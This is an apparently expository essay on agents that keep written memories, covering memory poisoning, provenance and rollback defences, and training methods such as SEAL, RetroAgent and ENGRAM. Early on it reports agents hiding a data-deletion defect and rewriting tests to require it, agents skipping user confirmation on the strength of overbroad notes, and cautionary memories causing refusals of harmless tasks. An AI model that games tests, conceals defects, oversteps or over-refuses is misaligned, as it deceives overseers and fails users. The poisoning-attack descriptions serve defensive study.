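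The model still affects how much harm a note can do. Sonnet 4.6 and Fable 5 each wrote its own notes after the same chores, and then Sonnet 4.6 acted without checking in 79% of everyday tasks, while Fable 5 did so in 5%. A safety test of the models without their notes would have found almost no difference, with both rates near zero. The test therefore has to include the memory and be repeated as the memory grows.

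Clearing the store also leaves the agent's past work in place. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, one defect let unknown users delete data. The agent hid this defect in 33 sessions, and in 30 of them it rewrote the test to require the defect. If a programmer later fixed the code, that test would fail, and even an agent with no memory might restore the defect to make it pass.

### Entries planted by outsiders

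The entries discussed so far all came from the agent's own work. An agent that reads web pages, emails or shared documents may also store statements from people who want to influence it. A planted entry can change how the agent handles tasks long after the session in which it saved the entry.

*MemEvoBench* (2026) tested agents with misleading entries in their memory and recorded unsafe outcomes in 76% of first-round cases, averaged over models and two kinds of task. When users also gave biased feedback, the rate rose from 72% in the first round to 88% in the third. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) cites earlier studies in which up to 99.8% of attempts to inject an entry succeeded.

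Reviewing the text of an entry before saving it can miss a false statement, because the statement can look like any other fact. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a screening step refused none of 360 planted entries. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that defences designed to spot hidden commands also fail, because many planted entries contain no command. Its experiments used a single model.

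### Provenance and authority

An entry's origin may show whether it is safe when its text cannot. Provenance is a record of where an entry came from and how software or a model has changed it since. Ordinary consolidation destroys this record. For example, when an agent summarises a web page in its own words, the note later looks like the agent's own conclusion. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that keeps the source, a trust level and the history of changes with each entry, and checks them before a risky action. With this system, the coding agent could use a note from a public forum to search for a bug, but not to authorise a payment.

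The simplest way to prevent laundering is to give a summary no more authority $A$ than its least trusted source:

$$A(\text{summary}) \le \min_i A(\text{source}_i)$$

This becomes too strict as memory accumulates. If one entry in ten comes from outside, a summary of 20 entries includes at least one with probability $1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$, so most such summaries lose their authority. *MemLineage* (2026) instead signs each entry cryptographically, links it to the entries it came from, and estimates how much each contributed. The record-keeping takes less than a millisecond per operation.

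Ranking trusted entries higher during retrieval has a similar drawback. One setting in *Utility Under Attack* subtracts 0.245 from the score of every untrusted entry, while similarity to the task can add at most 0.45. All else being equal, a trusted entry whose similarity adds more than 0.205 outranks every untrusted entry, even one that matches the task perfectly. The paper points out that the usual measure, the share of attacks that succeed, cannot distinguish a memory that resists attacks from one that has become useless.

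Provenance does not help with the notes that Liang and colleagues studied, because the user really had given the permission and the agent had written the note. Such notes also need to state who gave the permission, for which task and on what occasion. Liang and colleagues also suggest asking the user again before a remembered preference leads to an irreversible action. They have not tested either measure.

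### Separation, expiry and rollback

Users who share a memory store can affect each other's answers without meaning to. Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe a medical assistant that answers one diabetic patient's question with details from another patient's record. Giving each user a separate store prevents this, but lessons learned from one user then cannot help the others.

Merging information from several sources makes leaks harder to see. In another of their examples, two authorised emails list severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 for two employees. The memory summarises these as a range for European staff, and the agent promises a third employee £20,000, which no source supports.

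Expiry dates limit how long a bad entry can affect the model. On requests chosen because they had caused trouble in a pilot, a memory limited to recent events produced violations in about 10% to 20% of cases, however long the history grew, while several systems that searched the whole history reached 30% to 50%. But age is a crude criterion, and in *MemRiskBench* (2026), filtering memory by recency worked worse than no filtering. An old entry may be the one that records a prohibition, so permissions should probably expire sooner than restrictions.

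Software can also check retrieved memories before the model reads them. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that caught 97% of violations in a simulated medical practice and 98% in a simulated university office. Judging from its published scores, only about half of its medical warnings and 40% of its university warnings were correct. That many false alarms is tolerable if a warning only makes the agent answer without memory, but they would take a lot of work if a person had to investigate each one.

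Rollback returns the store to an earlier version. Shao and colleagues recommend a log that nobody can alter, saved versions known to be safe, and a safety test before each update takes effect. Ding and colleagues found that rollback was the least common capability among the systems they surveyed. They also note that deleting an entry often only stops retrieval from returning it, while copies and summaries of it remain. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that the safety of agents that edit themselves depends on both the version that runs and the material that supplies the next edit. A rollback therefore has to cover the stored trajectories too, since deleted rules can return through them. A record of which entries came from which others would show how far back to go.

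Each defence has drawbacks even when nobody is attacking. *The Price of Safety* (2026) groups defences by whether they operate when the agent writes, reads or acts on a memory, and some operate at more than one of these stages.

### Rules that make a model safer

The mechanism that weakens safeguards could also strengthen them if the stored lessons were about caution. Zhao and colleagues added records of refused harmful requests to GPT-4o's memory. This prevented most of the rise in unsafe behaviour, even when the memory also contained records of harmful tasks the agent had carried out. But the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks, a drawback that Dai and Wang's coding rules shared.

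Better-chosen examples can reduce false refusals. *Membrane* (2026) describes a written memory for a guard, a model that decides whether a request may go through. Its designers built the memory using harmless counterparts to harmful requests, then froze it and tested it on outside benchmarks. The memory cut false refusals from 16.0% to 9.1% on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, and from 56.9% to 33.5% on the harder OR-Bench-Hard. The share of plainly harmful requests that the guard blocked stayed at about 90%, so the lessons improved its precision on new cases but did not help it catch more of those requests.

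General warnings are less dependable. Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat memories as references and decide for itself. This raised its refusal rate for malicious requests from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. In *MemEvoBench*, safety guidelines in the system prompt lowered the rate of unsafe outcomes from 76.2% to 55.5% in question-answering tasks but had no effect in multi-step workflows.

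Models can also break an explicit prohibition stored in memory. Of the five small models in *MemRiskBench*, one obeyed all 24 "do not" rules and the other four each broke two or three. A failure rate of around 10% may be acceptable for a rule about style, but not for one about deleting customer data. A rule like that needs software that blocks the action.

### Reading the store

Written lessons have a safety advantage over trained weights because people can read them, whereas no one can search a fine-tuned model's weights for a learned tendency. Anyone who opens Sonnet 4.6's memory file can find the sentence saying that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation", see that it is too broad, and delete it.

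The wording of a note doesn't reliably predict its effect. Agents given notes that Liang and colleagues' judge model rated as narrow still acted without checking in 79% of cases, compared with 86% for the broadest notes. GPT-5.6 wrote much narrower notes than the Claude models, and only 15% of its permission notes stated a standing rule, yet its notes still led to more unsafe actions. A reviewer who approved only careful-sounding notes would have missed most of the danger. A better test is to run the agent with and without the note on tasks where it ought to stop.

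A large store is also hard to review as a whole, because entries can cause harm in combination, as the two severance emails did. In Song and colleagues' experiment, ReasoningBank's store grew to 665 entries. One person could read them in a day, but they form 220,780 pairs. Automatic checks can narrow the search, but a model that overlooks an entry's effect when acting on it may also overlook that effect when reviewing the entry.

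## When do the weights have to change instead?

People who build and use agents disagree about whether a frozen model with a growing store of lessons is learning. The Memento-Team think it is, because the system acts differently once its memory has changed. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, thinks notes cannot replace practice. If he is right, agents will get better at some kinds of work only when experience changes their weights. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published several methods for updating weights from experience.

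### Can notes replace practice?

*Memento-Skills* argues from the formula for the wrapped policy that writing to the store can count as learning. Writing changes the probabilities of the agent's actions, which changes its policy, and in reinforcement learning a policy change that earns more reward counts as learning. A character in the paper's dialogue compares this to levelling up in a game by collecting better items. The paper also compares the agent's skills to human motor skills. A new skill may be brittle and narrow, but repeated revision can turn it into a reliable routine. Stored programs best support this view. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash's game-playing programs earned more than Flash did when it chose each move itself.

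Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, compares teaching a language model to teaching the saxophone through notes. A student tries once, makes a mistake and leaves. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads this and tries to play Charlie Parker. However much the teacher improves the notes, nobody learns to play. Patel thinks users have no other way to teach language models. After spending more than a hundred hours building tools for his podcast, he rated the models five out of ten at tasks such as finding clips to post. His human editors became very good by noticing small things for themselves, without special exercises for each part of the job.

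He also describes two failures of memory. When he wrote essays with a model, its suggestions were bad for the first few paragraphs and improved once he showed it his rewrites, but the improvement was lost by the next session. After Claude Code summarised a long session, it often undid an optimisation they had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it. He expected summaries to work even less well outside software engineering, where less of the work is text.

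In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz replied to this essay, saying he was less sceptical about many of its points. In a later essay, reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel noted that AI companies were paying for practice environments to teach models skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argued that this would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job.

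The Memento-Team and Patel disagree partly about facts and partly about what "learning" means. The Memento-Team are describing the wrapped policy, while Patel is asking whether a model improves as an employee would.

One disagreement is over tacit skill, which people can use but can't fully put into words. Patel's essay-writing example is weaker evidence that the weights must change than it looks, because the model picked up his style from text in its context while its weights were frozen, and lost it only when the session ended. A wrapper that saved his rewritten paragraphs and showed them to the model next time might have kept much of the benefit. Learning the saxophone is a better example, because a beginner can't carry out the instructions however clear they are.

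They also differ on how far a store can help with cases it doesn't cover. Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* with Ministral 3 8B, a small open-weight model, on the harder types of household task in ALFWorld. The frozen model completed none of these tasks without records of past attempts. It completed 7% when given four retrieved records of the easier types, and 63% when given four of the harder types. The Memento-Team likewise found that skills transferred best when the library matched the subjects of the new questions.

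Learning during deployment avoids retraining costs, as the team says, but a frozen model has to reread its lessons every time it uses them. In *ENGRAM*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a frozen model with retrieved experience used an average of 81,000 input tokens per household task, while a trained model without it used 36,000.

### Training on text the model wrote itself

SEAL, which Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues published in 2025, has the model write its own training data. The model reads new material and writes several candidate training texts, called self-edits. The system fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each one and tests the copies. A self-edit gets a reward of 1 if its copy does better than the original model and 0 otherwise. The system then trains the model to write more self-edits like the successful ones.

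*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) reports how well this works for new facts. The model answered questions about encyclopedia passages it could no longer see. It scored 31.9% before training, 33.4% after ordinary fine-tuning on a passage, and 46.7% with SEAL. With 200 passages at once, ordinary fine-tuning reached 32.0% and SEAL 43.2%. These results fit Lampinen and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning works much better when the training data includes inferences drawn from the original documents.

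These scores do not show that SEAL is better than a memory store, because no version of the model had the passage in its context. A model that could retrieve the passage would probably answer most of the questions. A second test, on visual puzzles, compares SEAL with text alone. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, solved none of the puzzles from examples in its context, 10% after training on the examples, and 72.5% with SEAL. The test used only eight puzzles, and the researchers had removed those that were unsolvable under standard settings.

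SEAL takes a lot of compute because every self-edit needs its own fine-tuning run. Repeated updates can also cause catastrophic forgetting, which Behrouz and colleagues designed their sleep framework to reduce. Google Research's *The sleep framework* introduced it to a wider audience in October 2026. The framework divides part of the model into blocks that update at different rates, so that fast blocks absorb recent material and slow ones hold older knowledge. Sleep has two phases.

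The first phase, consolidation, protects what a fast block has learned before new training overwrites it. The system works out the block's next update but does not apply it yet. It adds a small set of new weights to the next slower block and trains only those, on text the model generates itself, until the model with the update imitates the model as it was before. Then it applies the update.

The second phase, dreaming, builds on SEAL. The model writes synthetic examples while randomly chosen parts of the network are switched on to mix in unrelated knowledge. The system keeps the examples that look most useful, plus a few random ones, and rewards those that improve a copy of the model fine-tuned on them. Anthropic also uses the word "dreaming" for revising written notes, but that process does not change the weights.

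On the encyclopedia questions, the full framework scored 48.9% for one passage and 46.2% for 200, 2 to 3 points above SEAL. Without dreaming, it scored about 36% on both, so most of the gain came from the self-written examples. On the puzzles, it scored 80%, less than one puzzle ahead of SEAL.

In the clearest test of forgetting, a model learned to translate Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other, having seen neither in pre-training. When the lessons were only in its context, it performed much worse than when it learned a single language. Ordinary fine-tuning did even worse on at least one of the languages. A model with three stages of consolidation came close to its single-language results on both. But the context-only model was a weaker baseline than a wrapper would be, because it had no store from which to retrieve the right lessons for each language.

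### Reinforcement learning with written lessons

Reinforcement learning is closer to practice in Patel's sense, since the model acts, gets a result and adjusts. GRPO, for example, compares several attempts at the same task and makes the actions in the better ones more likely. It works poorly on tasks the model almost never completes. If a model succeeds 2.6% of the time and makes eight attempts, the probability that all eight fail is $0.974^8 \approx 0.81$, and if the failures all get the same score, GRPO has no better attempt to reinforce.

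Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, address this by having the agent review each attempt. The agent writes a lesson, predicts whether the attempt succeeded, and estimates the share $\phi$ of the task that it completed. The system adds a bonus to the ordinary reward:

$$R^{\text{int}} = \max(0,\ \phi - \Phi)$$

$\Phi$ is the highest success rate of any earlier group of attempts at the same task. Suppose a shopping agent finds the right product but buys the wrong size, and estimates that it completed 0.6 of the task. If its best earlier success rate was 0.25, the bonus is 0.35. If that rate was 0.75, there is no bonus, because the agent can already do better.

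RetroAgent puts the lessons in a memory store. In the next round, the agent makes half its attempts with retrieved lessons and half without, so it also practises working without them. GRPO updates the weights using all the attempts. In one version of RetroAgent, training also improves the agent's reviews by rewarding correct predictions of success.

With Qwen2.5-7B, this version succeeded on 82.3% of tasks in the WebShop store, compared with 66.9% for GRPO alone. When the researchers switched off memory during the test, the model still succeeded on 77.1%. They conclude that it had largely absorbed the feedback into its weights.

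The comparison with GRPO exaggerates the benefit of reflection because RetroAgent also changes how GRPO adds up rewards over an attempt. That change alone raised GRPO's success rate to 74.7%. Compared with this higher baseline, RetroAgent gained 7.6 points with its memory and 2.4 without it, and the 2.4-point gain is about the size of the variation between runs. During training, success fell from 74.7% to 70.1% when the system chose lessons by similarity alone, although those runs varied a lot. It rose to 78.6% when the system also took into account how useful each lesson had been and gave rarely used ones a chance.

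Practice can improve a model far more than written advice. The strongest evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a single wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The frozen model solved 2.6% of the puzzles, and 4.3% with Reflexion's written criticism. Training it with GRPO raised the score to 11.2%, and training it with RetroAgent raised it to 38.3%. A stronger frozen model than this one might make better use of notes, and the Reflexion score comes from earlier work.

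### Learning to use a memory

Ferraz and colleagues used training for a different purpose, to teach models to make better use of retrieved records. They fine-tuned small models on successful attempts at the easier types of task, with two retrieved records in the context of each example. These records came from a scripted expert and included some failures. The researchers then tested the models on harder types of task left out of training, with records of those types now in the store. For example, a model trained to clean objects might have to heat one.

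The table gives success rates in per cent on 61 hard tasks in ALFWorld (AW) and 64 in ScienceWorld (SW).

| | Ministral 3 8B, AW | Gemma 3 4B, AW | Qwen2.5 7B, AW | Ministral 3 8B, SW | Gemma 3 4B, SW | Qwen2.5 7B, SW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, with records | 47.5 | 4.9 | 70.5 | 18.8 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| Trained, no records at all | 34.4 | 1.6 | 21.3 | 15.6 | 6.3 | 7.8 |
| Trained without records, tested with them | 67.2 | 3.3 | 70.5 | 28.1 | 7.8 | 23.4 |
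| Trained and tested with records | 88.5 | 73.8 | 90.2 | 42.2 | 6.2 | 29.7 |

On ALFWorld's hard tasks, memory alone beat training alone with all three models. Ministral scored 98.6% on the easier task types after training, but little of this improvement carried over to the hard ones. Training with records in the context worked much better, especially for Gemma, which had hardly benefited from records before. A model can therefore learn how to use its memory, and teaching it this may be more useful than teaching it the content of the records. On ScienceWorld, however, none of these methods helped Gemma.

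Ministral did not need a large store of expert records. It still did well with five records per task type, or with records from a larger model that made more mistakes. On ALFWorld, it benefited from a record of its own first attempt, although none of the 61 first attempts in the store had succeeded. On ScienceWorld, records of its own attempts made it worse. With an empty store, it lost its advantage over the model trained without records.

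### When a record can leave the store

Once a model has trained on some experience, keeping records of that experience in its memory may waste tokens. Yang and colleagues built ENGRAM to decide which experience to train on and which records to remove from retrieval afterwards. It makes both decisions separately for each skill, such as choosing product options in a store.

A skill enters training if the model already performs it well enough, or if the store has at least two successful records from a stronger teacher model. The second condition matters because a model may need training most on skills it can't yet perform. Removing that condition lowered success on ALFWorld from 90.3% to 85.8%. The system trains the selected skills into a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be loaded or removed without changing the original model.

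Next, ENGRAM tests the skill on examples it kept out of training. It compares the trained model without retrieved records ($A_W$) with the original model that has them ($A_M$). The records leave retrieval only if

$$A_W - A_M \ge \delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_W > \alpha$$

where $\delta$ is the required margin and $\alpha$ is a minimum score. The minimum stops the system from removing records just because both versions do badly. If a skill fails the test, its records stay, and the system may still use the adapter together with them.

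Yang and colleagues tried this on 600 records for HotpotQA's multi-article questions, with a minimum score of 50%. Three of the five skills passed. After training, the model was worse at parsing complex questions than it had been with retrieval, so those records stayed. It improved on questions with several answers but still scored below the minimum. The table compares four policies for the same trained model on new questions, scored by word overlap with the reference answers (F1).

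| Policy | Records available | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 600 | 71.1 |
| Remove records after training | 13 | 66.8 |
| Remove records at random | 269 | 67.6 |
| Remove records that pass the test | 269 | 70.9 |

Using the test, ENGRAM removed more than half of the records, and performance fell by about 0.2 points (95% interval from a loss of 0.6 to a gain of 0.2). Removing every record used in training lowered performance by 4.3 points, so training on a record does not guarantee that the model can perform as well without it. ENGRAM archives removed records instead of deleting them, so total storage does not shrink.

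Yang and colleagues also compared memory and training on six benchmarks with Qwen3-8B, giving each version the same experience. Crafter is a survival game, WebQuestions tests general knowledge, and FinQA requires calculations from financial reports. All scores are out of 100.

| | Crafter | ALFWorld | WebShop | HotpotQA | WebQuestions | FinQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, with memory | 26.9 | 82.1 | 75.0 | 64.2 | 50.6 | 64.0 |
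| Trained, no memory at test | 30.8 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 68.0 | 51.5 | 66.9 |
| ENGRAM (both) | 34.2 | 90.3 | 83.4 | 71.5 | 53.7 | 69.3 |

Training alone beat memory alone by 1 to 4 points, and the combination beat memory alone by 3 to 8. Training probably did better here because these experiments, unlike those of Ferraz and colleagues, did not withhold whole types of task from training. The main experiments used a single round of training from the original model, so they do not show whether a skill would survive several later rounds once its records were no longer in the store.

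### Choosing a route

| | Written memory | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A lesson can help on the next task | A change takes data collection, training and testing |
| Cost | Cheap to start, then extra tokens on every use | Expensive to start, then shorter contexts |
| Reversibility | Operators can delete one entry, though copies and past work may keep its influence | Operators can unload an adapter, but lose everything trained into it |
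| Inspection | People can read each entry | People can read the training data, but not what the model learned from it |
| Forgetting | Retrieval can miss an entry, and rewriting can destroy it | Later training can damage earlier abilities |
| Reach | Limited to what the model can do with the text | Can add abilities, but may also affect unrelated tasks |

Memory suits information that is new, rare or likely to change. The lock-file rule, for example, came from one failure, works as soon as the agent reads it, and becomes wrong if the company changes its build server. Memory is also the only choice for a company that uses its model through an API that doesn't offer fine-tuning.

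Training makes more sense for a stable skill that the agent uses constantly. On ALFWorld, the trained model without memory read about 45,000 fewer input tokens per task than the frozen model with memory. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, that saves 4.5 cents per task, so a $500 training project would pay for itself after about 11,000 tasks. But fewer tokens do not always mean faster work. On ALFWorld's household tasks, the trained model took 61 seconds per task and full ENGRAM took 66, compared with 44 for the frozen model. On WebQuestions, both were faster than the frozen model.

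Training is also the better choice when the model fails even with a correct, specific lesson in its context. The developer then has to supply either rewards for partial success or a teacher that can demonstrate the skill. If the model succeeds with the lesson in its context, the fault is in how lessons are written or retrieved, and fixing that costs less than training.

Written memory and training work well together. An agent can start with written memory, which also collects training data as the agent works. Its developers can later train it on the skills it needs most often, teach it to use retrieved records, and leave facts that change in the memory store. They can then use ENGRAM's test to find which records the agent no longer needs.

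If the training data includes sessions in which the agent followed an overbroad note from its memory store, such as one telling it not to ask for confirmation, the habit may become part of the base policy. Clearing the store would not then restore the original behaviour. ENGRAM's test might not detect the habit, because it measures task performance, and Yang and colleagues warn that it does not establish safety. Developers therefore need to screen records before training on them and keep the original weights.
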